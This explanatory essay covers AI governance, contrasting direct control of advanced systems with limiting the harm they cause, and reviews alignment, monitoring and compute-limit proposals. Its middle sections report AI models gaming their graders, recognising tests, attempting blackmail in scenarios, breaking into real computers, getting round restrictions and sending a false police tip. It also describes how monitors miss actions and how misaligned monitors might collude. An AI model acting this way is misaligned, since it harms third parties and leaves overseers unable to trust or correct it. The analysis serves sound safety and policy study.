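# Governing Advanced AI: Controlling the Systems or Limiting the Scale of Catastrophe

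## What is the difference between controlling an AI system and limiting the harm it can do?

Governments and developers can protect people from highly capable AI systems in two broad ways. Direct control means acting on the systems themselves: deciding which ones may be built, training them to pursue the goals their developers or users intend (alignment), restricting what they may do and who may use them, and keeping the means to stop them. Harm limitation means assuming that some systems will fail anyway, or that people will deliberately use them to cause harm (misuse), and preparing so that the damage stays small. How much to rely on each matters more as AI approaches superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, because mistakes then do more damage and a system that has gone wrong is harder to stop.

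Suppose an electricity company installs an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, and lets it open and close circuit breakers across a region of five million people. Most companies don't go this far now. Utilities use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, as Wilden (2026) reported in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, and they hesitate to go further partly because they cannot audit the results. But the US Department of Energy is already paying for AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to Larson (2026) in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

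Suppose the agent starts disconnecting cities. A hacker may have taken over its instructions, or its training may have left it with a goal that a blackout serves. An engineer who relies on direct control would have tested the agent for such goals before installing it, kept the breakers on the biggest lines out of its reach, required an operator's approval for any large disconnection, and fitted an off switch. A colleague who works on harm limitation assumes the bad command goes through and asks how many people would lose power, for how long, and what would happen to them in the meantime. She buys generators for the hospitals, divides the grid into sections so that a failure in one does not black out the rest, and has crews practise restarting it from nothing. These measures don't make the agent behave better, but they limit the harm from a blackout, including one caused by an ice storm.

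### Where each approach acts

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-step chain from an AI system to a disaster. First, someone develops a capability. It then diffuses, meaning that it becomes available to various users. Next, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, or it operates without a user, as can happen in some cases of lost control. An initial harm follows, and then a wider impact in lives, money or national security. In the paper's example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write deceptive emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs when he gets into the company's files, and the wider impact occurs later, when he sells them to a foreign state that copies a weapon.

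Bernardi and colleagues call measures at the first two links capability-modifying, because they change which capabilities exist or who has them. They call everything after that adaptation, which reduces the resulting damage without changing the AI or its spread. They compare the two approaches to cutting carbon emissions and adjusting to a warmer climate. Adaptation comes in three kinds. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or more costly. Defence reduces the initial harm when a harmful use does occur, and remedy reduces the harm that follows from it.

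| Link in the chain | In the grid case | A measure just before it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A developer trains an agent that can run a grid | Testing it for unwanted goals | Capability-modifying |
| Diffusion | Utilities gain access to it | Supplying it only to vetted utilities | Capability-modifying |
| Use | The agent orders a mass disconnection | Keeping the main breakers out of its reach | Avoidance |
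| Initial harm | Cities lose power | Dividing the grid into sections | Defence |
| Impact | Patients die and water pumps stop | Hospital generators, practised restarts | Remedy |

Direct control means measures that act on the AI system itself, governing whether anyone builds it, what it aims at, what it may do, who may use it, and whether people can stop it. These measures cover the first two rows and part of the third. Harm limitation means reducing how large a harm becomes if a system fails or someone misuses it, and those measures are mostly in the last two rows.

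So the distinction between the two approaches differs slightly from the one Bernardi and colleagues draw. They count keeping the agent away from the main breakers as adaptation because the agent's capabilities stay the same, but it limits what the system may do and is therefore direct control. So is human approval of high-stakes decisions, which they classify as defence. A few avoidance measures belong to neither approach. A prison sentence for sabotaging the grid may deter people from trying, but it doesn't change any AI system or make the blackout smaller if someone goes ahead.

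Resilience is a related term that writers define differently. Here it means the capacity of a society to withstand, adapt to and recover from harm, whatever its source. Bernardi and colleagues define it as the capacity to adapt, which they break into a repeating cycle of assessing a risk, choosing a response, then carrying it out and measuring whether it worked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, divides resilience into resisting, absorbing, recovering from and adapting to shocks. Harm-limiting measures such as generators and restart drills make a region more resilient. But resilience and harm limitation overlap only partly, because the report's "resist" category includes measures that make a shock less likely, such as a second login check that keeps intruders out of accounts.

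### Probability and magnitude

Risk managers usually describe a risk by the events that might happen, their consequences and their likelihood, a definition that Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, adopts for AI. With numbers attached, the same three ingredients give expected harm:

expected harm = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + p₃m₃ + … = Σ pᵢmᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of event i over some period, say a year, and mᵢ is the magnitude of the harm if it happens. Direct control mostly lowers the p's, and harm limitation lowers the m's. This distinction depends on what counts as the event. Dividing the grid into sections lowers the magnitude if the event is "the agent orders a mass disconnection", but it lowers the probability if the event is "the whole region goes dark". Since harm limitation starts from the failure or misuse of an AI system, that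 failure or misuse should count as the event, as in the first example.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the grid agent has a 2 per cent chance each year of ordering a mass disconnection, and that the resulting blackout would kill 1,000 people. Leaving other events aside, the expected harm is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 deaths a year. Better testing halves the probability, which reduces the expected harm to 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 deaths a year. Generators and restart drills halve the deaths instead, which gives the same expected harm, 0.02 × 500 = 10. But in the worst year, 1,000 people die with better testing and 500 with generators and drills. Better testing has the advantage of making blackouts less likely. If each year's chance is independent, the chance of at least one such blackout over two decades is about 18 per cent with better testing and about 33 per cent with generators and drills.

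Which of the two is preferable depends on whether a thousand deaths in one blackout are exactly twice as bad as five hundred. They may well be worse than that. If neighbouring regions can take in the patients from a small disaster but not from a large one, the second five hundred casualties bring further deaths with them, and the policy that lowers the ceiling is worth more than the sum suggests. (Some writers go further and argue that the very worst events account for most of the expected harm from AI.)

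The 2 per cent figure is hard to verify because there is no long record of grid agents going wrong, whereas an inspector can at least measure the fuel in hospital tanks. This gives harm limitation a real advantage when the failure is an accident, but a smaller one when the agent, or the person directing it, also tries to disable the generators.

### Degrees of lost control

The failures that worry people most are called loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term for scenarios in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer, and in which regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". By that standard, if a grid agent trips the wrong line and an operator overrules it a minute later, the agent has made a mistake but control has not been lost. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* words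 the second condition slightly differently, as "no clear path to regaining control". The difference would matter if engineers knew exactly how to get the grid back, but only by sending crews to replace the controls in every substation by hand. The report's definition covers that case because recovery would be extremely costly, but the Singapore one arguably does not, because the path is clear.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to sort such cases by degree. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to put a price on. They then considered how severe each outcome was (how many people it affected, and how badly) and how persistent (how hard it would be to interrupt the harm). This gave them three categories:

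- Deviation causes some harm but is easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion, which Stix and colleagues took from an American government threshold for a national-level cyberattack on data and adjusted for inflation. They do not count deviation as loss of control.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though still possible, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the twelve scenarios fall here.
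- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. The remaining four scenarios fall here, and all four end in human extinction.

An agent that locked engineers out of their control rooms and kept a region dark for three weeks would be an example of bounded loss of control. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are rough. They used a single dollar estimate for both severity and persistence because the scenarios contained too little information about persistence to estimate it separately. Their chart therefore has no place for harm that is enormous but brief, or slight but impossible to stop, even though limiting these two kinds of harm poses very different problems.

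The upper boundary of the bounded category is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. An ordinary catastrophe can still be immense. Chin gives the examples of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global political and social order, and treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk. Existential catastrophes differ from other catastrophes because they are permanent. If a blackout across a continent killed four million people in one winter, the survivors could still rebuild the grid and decide never to install such an agent again. After an existential catastrophe, nobody could do either, so the remedy in the last row of the table would be impossible.

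All these definitions concern control of the AI. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, think this leaves out what people want control for. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they point out that people can lose it through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining control of anything. Control also comes in levels. If a city's grid agent goes rogue but its hospitals and water pumps run on their own power supply, the city has lost control of the agent but kept much of its control over what its residents care about. On this definition, limiting harm is a way of staying in control. The definition is very broad, and Chin and colleagues accept that it means loss of control has existed for a long time, at levels of AI far below superintelligence. The narrower definitions are more useful for deciding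 whether anyone can still stop a particular system.

### Measures near the line

To classify a measure, it helps to check whether it acts on the AI system and whether it still reduces the harm after the system has failed or someone has misused it. A measure can do both.

**Limits on an agent's permissions.** Suppose the grid agent may disconnect one district at a time and needs an operator's approval for more. This is direct control, since it restricts what the system may do. It also limits the harm, because an agent that goes wrong blacks out one district instead of forty. Stix and colleagues expect limits of this sort to reduce the risk of harm as well as its severity and persistence. Whether the limit still contains the harm when other controls fail depends on how it is enforced. A capable agent might get around a rule that exists only in software, or persuade a badly informed operator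 to lift it, and Stix and colleagues warn of both possibilities with more advanced systems. The limit would then fail along with the rest of direct control, and the harm would be as great as if the limit had never existed. If no cable runs from the agent's computers to the other districts' breakers, the limit is much more likely to survive the agent's failure.

An **emergency shutdown switch** is first a form of direct control, because the definition of direct control includes whether people can stop a system. The switch prevents harm if it is used before the agent has cut anything off, but only limits the harm if it is used an hour into a blackout. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists automated shutdown among the ways to absorb a cyberattack, because it can isolate infected machines while backup systems keep essential services going. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher,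 2026) includes automatic kill switches among the tools for containment, which means stopping the spread and operation of a system that is already out of control. It compares them to automatic trading halts on a stock exchange.

The switch is also tied to harm limitation because using it can cause damage. If the agent has been balancing supply and demand every second, turning it off may cause the feared blackout unless operators can still run the grid by hand. In the extreme cases Gruetzemacher considers, authorities would have to shut down power infrastructure on purpose, and he argues that they are more likely to give the order if they know society can cope with the result. A region with generators and trained crews can order a shutdown early because the outage would do less harm there.

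Suppose a developer has a model that is very good at finding flaws in the software that runs power grids, and withholds it from the public for six months. Bernardi and colleagues classify staged release, in which a developer makes a system available step by step, as a measure affecting diffusion. That makes it direct control, because it determines who may use the system and when. Yet they recommend it because it gives society more time to adapt. The delay alone only postpones an attack by six months. An attacker who later gets the model can do less harm with it only if utilities have used that time to repair their software, and those repairs are harm limitation.

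## What would developers need in order to control a highly capable system?

A developer can keep the grid agent away from the main breakers, or train it never to want a blackout. Both are direct control, but they fail in different ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom organized the discussion of control in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* around this distinction. He used "capability control" to mean limiting what a system can do. It includes confining the system to a closed environment, rewarding it for cooperating, keeping it less able or less informed than it could be, and fitting tripwires that shut it down if it behaves suspiciously. "Motivation selection" means shaping what the system wants. A developer might write out its goals in full, give it only modest ones, start with a system whose motives are already decent and then make it smarter, or have it work out what people would want if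 they thought about it longer.

Bostrom considered capability control a temporary and auxiliary measure at best. A limit protects people against the moves its designers thought of, but a system much more intelligent than they are will probably find others. How much more such a system could do is disputed. Limits also make a system less useful, so somebody will eventually loosen them, and from then on people's safety depends on its goals. But nobody can inspect a model's goals nearly as directly as an engineer can check whether a cable runs from its computers to a breaker.

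### Training first, limits behind it

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI developers, plans to use both methods. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI) that matches or beats 99 per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They concentrate on misuse and on misalignment, which they define as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. An agent that burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance is mistaken, not misaligned, and they expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most such mistakes.

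The plan for dealing with misalignment starts with training. Developers try to judge the model's work accurately, use those judgements to train it, and look for unusual situations in which it might still behave badly. They then assume that some of this has failed, so they give the model only the access its job requires, log what it does and use other systems to check for suspicious behaviour. To prevent misuse, they test whether a model has dangerous capabilities. If it does, they train it to refuse harmful requests, restrict it to vetted users where necessary, monitor how people use it and protect it from theft.

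Shah and colleagues give limits a more permanent role than Bostrom did, partly because they are planning for less powerful systems. They leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. They also assume that capabilities will not leap ahead of the computing power and research effort put into them, so developers can test each safeguard on one generation of models before the next arrives. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time, since AI may come to do much of the research. But the assumption rules out a system that is suddenly far more capable than anything its developers have tested, and Bostrom's objection to relying on limits still applies to such a system.

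A developer also needs reason to believe that its safeguards are good enough. Shah and colleagues want a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe. The easiest argument to make is that the model couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried, but they warned in 2025 that this argument might soon stop applying. A developer would then have to argue that it would notice a harmful action in time to stop it, that training gave the model the intended goal, or that researchers understand the model's inner workings well enough to certify it. Shah and colleagues consider themselves far from being able to make the last of these arguments, so a developer has to rely on the quality of its training and supervision.

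### Goals and supervision

Training requires a correct specification of what the developer wants. Suppose the electricity company scores its agent on balancing supply and demand at the lowest cost. The agent could raise its score by cutting off a mountain district that is expensive to supply every winter. The company can add a penalty for outages, and then another for the next problem, but it will only penalise the problems it has noticed. Bostrom gave the example of a machine whose goal is to make people smile, which it could achieve by paralysing their faces into permanent grins.

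One way round this is to have people judge the system's behaviour as it learns, instead of writing every rule beforehand. This works only if those people can tell good work from bad. Shah and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, whose moves a human supervisor would struggle to judge. A power grid operator would have the same trouble with a plan to reroute electricity through forty substations in two seconds.

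They propose amplified oversight, which means using AI to help people supervise AI. In one version, two copies of a model each try to point out flaws in the other's answer, and a human judge decides between them. If one copy proposes a rerouting plan that would overload a line near a hospital, the other should point to that line. The judge could never have found the problem herself among forty substations, but she can check the claim by looking up the line's rated load. The aim is for her to judge as well as she would if she understood all the model's reasons and had unlimited time to think.

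Shah and colleagues hypothesize that every hard question can be broken down into questions that people can answer, and the method depends on this being true. They also note that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions, in which case someone would have to model the bias and correct for it. Even an accurate judge scores only what the model does, and two models can do the same thing for different reasons.

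### Models that learn to please the grader

In a well-known experiment, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game learned instead to run to the right. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* to introduce a more troubling version of the mistake. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model trained this way may come to pursue whatever it believes the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intended, such a model behaves exactly like one that has the intended goal.

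To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to either keep an explicit promise to be honest or break it to finish the work. A model that cared only about what its developers wanted should have followed the leadership's preference in both cases.

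They ran this test on snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of its training, with about 300 trials for each measurement:

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late snapshot's 87 per cent was close to its rate before it had read any invented documents. It was already breaking the promise most of the time, and it mostly stopped when it came to believe that the grader wanted honesty. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with morally neutral choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the snapshots sided with the grader more as training went on, while their preferences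 between other authorities changed comparatively little. The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. A version trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

The o3 snapshots came from a training run without safety training, so we can't infer from these figures how often the product OpenAI released would break a promise. The strength of the trend also varied from test to test. The experiment does show that ordinary training for capability can make a model more responsive to its grader, and that nobody would see this from its scores. Collecting more varied training examples may not help, because a model that predicts the grader correctly will score well on all of them.

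This also makes it harder for developers to get the tests they need, ones that the model treats the same as real use. A model that aims for a good mark from its grader will also aim for one from a safety examiner. Højmark and colleagues observed models recognising that they were being tested. OpenAI's gpt-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and the users as a test, and submitted the code that the users wanted. This apparently good behaviour may show only what the model predicted the examiner would reward. Planting beliefs through training documents is meant to avoid this problem, because the prompt then contains no suspicious instruction for the model to recognise.

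Better results on an existing test are therefore hard to interpret. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that leading models committed blackmail and corporate espionage in invented scenarios, and has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. Its later case studies, from July 2026, include agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. The progress could mean that newer models have better goals, or that they recognise blackmail tests. Evidence from outside the tests would help to decide between these explanations, and some emerged by accident in 2026.

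### Unintended actions on real systems

In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. They were also running without the cyber safeguards of the released versions, which is normal for such tests.

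These models mistook the real world for a test, the opposite of the mistake that examiners usually worry about. The misunderstanding explains only part of their behaviour, because when Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, its Claude Mythos 5 model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still continued the attack. In the models' favour, they kept to the exercise they had been given, sometimes tried to stop it, and never tried to hide their actions.

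Finding these incidents took a long time. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search had missed a set of transcripts, and the company didn't find the fourth incident, which dated from January, in that set until August. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is fairly good evidence that such behaviour was rare in the company's own testing, though it would be better if the reviewer had not been a model from the same family as the ones under review.

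A month later, Anthropic disclosed milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have, run commands on a server, and got past restrictions on data and on its own web access. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and notified each agency. Most were examples of what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

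In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. On 18 July, it was working through a test in which it made up example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and then performed them. One of the pages was a police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the form there, indicating that it might have information about one of the killings, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic found out 72 days later, on 28 September, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder*. It told the police nine days after that, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*.

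The tip wasted no detective's time because the website marked it as spam and never forwarded it. That safeguard belonged to the recipient, and it would have worked equally well against a prank message from a person. Anthropic's own supervision found the tip after 72 days, a delay that was mostly an embarrassment for something this minor. Supervision that took 72 days to notice that an agent had disconnected a city would be useless.

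The company's response combined both of Bostrom's methods. It is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, and in the meantime it has cut off live web access in all its internal tests, according to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026). The cut-off should prevent another false tip from a test, but it also makes the tests less like real use, because customers use Claude on the live web. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had already paused some training after the earlier incidents, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping development.

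Faster supervision is possible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious ones as they happen. It checks whether a model is trying to escape its test environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet. If so, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier might well have prevented the four break-ins. It is less clear whether it would have stopped the false tip, since Haiku was supposed to be using webpages and the problem was what it typed.

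### What a monitor misses

Even a fast and accurate monitor lets some actions through, and at scale the number can be large. Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions a day, one in a million of them is harmful, and the monitor stops 99 per cent of the harmful ones in time. All three figures are invented. Over a year:

harmful actions = 10,000,000 × 0.000001 × 365 = 3,650

harmful actions that get through = 3,650 × 0.01 ≈ 36

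A company could tolerate a monitor that misses thirty-six harmful actions a year, about one every ten days, if each were a false tip that ended up in a spam folder, but not if any one of them could black out a region and kill a thousand people. To reduce such blackouts to an average of one a century, the monitor could miss only one harmful action in 365,000, so it would have to catch about 99.9997 per cent of them. The company would do better to make sure that no single action can black out a region. How good the monitor must be depends on how much harm one action can do, which depends partly on the permissions the developer grants and partly on how well the rest of the world is prepared.

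A rate of one in a million is broadly consistent with what developers have measured. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises Anthropic's own monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview, which found that the model got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01 per cent of its responses and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002 per cent. At 10 million responses a day, that could mean up to 1,000 circumventions and 20 clear cases of dishonesty. Most would presumably do no damage, but the figures include only what the monitoring found.

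False alarms add to the difficulty. If the monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand, it raises about 10,000 false alarms a day along with roughly ten real ones. People who find a real problem only once in a thousand alerts soon stop looking carefully. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring in layers. A system that uses little computing power checks everything and passes the most suspicious cases to a more capable system that uses more. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts worked similarly, and its first scan passed on about 2 per cent.

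The arithmetic also assumes that harmful actions are accidents, which the monitor catches at a steady rate. An agent that intends harm might wait until it expects to get away with it, and then the 99 per cent catch rate measured on past accidents is poor evidence that the monitor will catch it. The monitors may be AI systems too, with the same faults as the agent. Shah and colleagues warn that misaligned monitors might choose not to report what they see, and they want any safety case based on supervision to hold up against such collusion.

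### Keeping the model in one place, and stopping it

A developer can withdraw a model only while it controls every copy. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company shut off access for everyone, as American Banker's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order* reported. This showed that a developer can turn off a leading commercial model running on computers it controls, but it did not test whether a developer could stop a model that was trying to keep running.

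To run a copy of a model elsewhere, a thief would need its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Shah and colleagues want to limit how many people can access the weights without anyone else's approval. Researchers would work through interfaces that let them do their jobs without handling the weights directly, and the developer could then concentrate its defences on those interfaces. Shah and colleagues also describe a scenario in which a misaligned model recruits a malicious outsider to help smuggle out its own weights. Protecting against theft doesn't help with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights and the developer can no longer restrict or withdraw it.

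Stopping a system also requires someone to notice the problem in time and someone with the authority to act on it. A developer could arrange all of this for its own models and still leave the public exposed. Shah and colleagues point out that if other developers do not take the same precautions, an attacker can switch to a less secure system. Every company building the most capable models would have to take these precautions, whether by agreement or by law.

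## What would governments need in order to keep every such system under control?

A law binds only the developers that a government's courts and police can reach. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimate that if the United States made its own companies stop, the nearest Chinese developer would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but nobody made other countries follow, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The researchers expect companies to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it, so they want governments to prevent anyone from building it, possibly for decades.

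Governments would have to find out who is building dangerous systems, wherever they are, and be able to stop them. Most proposals start with computing power. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from a handful of manufacturers.

### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues measure a model by how many arithmetic operations its training takes. Under their proposed agreement, nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Anyone planning to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from a coalition of states and would train under its supervision, while smaller training runs would need no approval. Some existing models exceed the limit, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could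 keep using existing models and could still build specialised ones, such as those for self-driving cars.

To check that everyone complies, intelligence agencies and police would first look for the AI chips that already exist, using supply-chain records, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. They would track new chips from the factory onwards. Inspectors inside data centres would check whether the chips there were running existing models or training new ones. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

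Scher and colleagues reject two easier ways to monitor chips. Tracking only new chips would leave too many old ones unmonitored, and the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the total. Letting countries declare their own chips wouldn't work either, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding some.

It is possible to estimate what somebody could do with sixteen hidden chips. Assume that each performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly half an H100's rated speed at a common level of precision:

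time to reach the ban = 10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 4 years

The chips would pass the 10²² mark in about two weeks, so a small unapproved project could escape notice. But they would need four years to reach the level that the agreement bans outright.

Better algorithms would shrink that margin quickly. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed for a given level of capability falls to a third every year. After four years at that rate, a developer would need 3⁴ = 81 times fewer operations. The same sixteen chips could then produce, in about eighteen days, a model as capable as the one that first took them four years. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually for home computers. Progress can also come in sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations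 needed by a factor of about seven, which would take nearly two years at the usual rate.

Scher and colleagues would therefore ban the research as well. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors could also require permitted training runs to use methods from an approved list. An unfamiliar technique would then be evidence of forbidden research.

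This is the least convincing part of the plan. A better algorithm can start as a few pages of notes, which are harder to detect than a data centre that needs land and a power supply. As AI models take over more of the research, inspectors will also learn less from interviewing human researchers. Scher and colleagues recognise that once models can automate much of AI development, or cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. That would take more intrusive inspections.

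A country could also break the agreement openly. Members would respond with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to other ways of disrupting the project. They might not have long, because the agreement leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI. A country that expelled the inspectors could therefore start training almost at once. If members instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version partly because it is politically easier, and they are optimistic that good verification and enough political will would stop a defector in time.

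Neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. Scher and colleagues think leaders would act if they understood the danger, and they suggest starting with smaller steps, such as transparency measures, that could build up to the full agreement.

### Caps on computation, and liability for harm

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes limits that a single country could start to impose at home. Developers would have to account for the computation they use, and the government would cap both the total used to train a model and the rate at which the model runs. A limit on training alone would not address speed, and a grid agent that thinks a thousand times faster than its operators is harder to supervise than the same agent running slowly.

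Aguirre suggests building the caps into AI chips, as phone makers build security features into handsets. The few companies that make the chips could then do part of the enforcement. Scher and colleagues, however, consider such mechanisms immature and point out that the owner of a chip in an unknown location could refuse to update its firmware (low-level software). Hardware caps would therefore work best on chips that inspectors can already find.

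He also wants strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if nobody can prove the developer was careless. If the grid agent had all three properties and blacked out a region, its developer would owe compensation even if it had tested the agent thoroughly. Developers of more limited systems, such as a program that only forecasts electricity demand, could qualify for a safe harbour from this liability. This would give companies a financial reason to leave out autonomy they don't need.

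Liability deters a company only from harms it might have to pay for. A large company could compensate a region for a blackout, but no company could pay for a war, and no one could sue after human extinction. Aguirre therefore combines liability with the caps, and would require developers of the most dangerous systems to give extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before building them. He accepts that containing AI in the longer term would take international agreements.

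### Threatening to sabotage rivals

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a way to restrain states that don't trust each other enough to sign a treaty. If one country gets close to building superintelligence, its rivals have a reason to wreck the project before it finishes, because the country may be able to dominate them if it succeeds, and they may suffer along with everyone else if it loses control of the system. Since every government can foresee this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

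A rival would probably begin with spying and covert sabotage. For example, an insider might spoil a training run. The rival could then move on to open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply, and finally to missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think leading states are already in this position, because an AI project is much easier to disrupt than to protect.

In the RAND commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr question the comparison between sabotaging a rival's AI project and nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence relies on a threat to retaliate after an obvious attack. Sabotage has to happen before the rival succeeds, when others can only estimate its progress, so it is closer to a preventive strike on a weapons programme. The attacker may misjudge how close the rival is, or fail to stop a project spread over many sites.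 Bombing a nuclear power's data centres may also start a far worse war than the one the attacker feared.

Even fairly good intelligence could lead to a mistaken attack. As an invented example, suppose each of two rivals has a 5 per cent chance every year of mistaking an ordinary commercial project for a bid for dominance. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in a decade is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Not every mistake would lead to an attack, but a government that expects sabotage may also hide its projects better, which makes the next mistake more likely.

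Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make this less dangerous by spelling out the steps of escalation beforehand and building data centres far from cities. They also want rivals to be able to distinguish acceptable AI projects from destabilising ones. These measures would help, but the last requires much of the inspection that a treaty would, and some agreement about what counts as destabilising. Without a definite line, each government has to guess what will provoke the other. MIRI's agreement sets the line at 10²⁴ operations, and inspectors could show that a country had crossed it.

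### The law at the end of 2026

No government has adopted anything close to these designs. Recent American state laws and a draft federal law impose duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That threshold is a hundred times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. The federal draft sets penalties of up to $1 million a day.

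President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), relies on voluntary cooperation. It directed the National Security Agency (NSA) to use classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A separate clause ruled out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing. The order also included some measures to limit harm, including a clearing house to coordinate the repair of software flaws and help for rural hospitals and local utilities to get cybersecurity tools.

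Ten days later, the Commerce Department used an export-control order to take Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and waited for approval before releasing it more widely. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that these steps amount to licensing. In August the administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework but declined to publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework leaves out open models and that its designers did not intend it for developers in adversarial nations. The framework therefore does little about a careless developer abroad.

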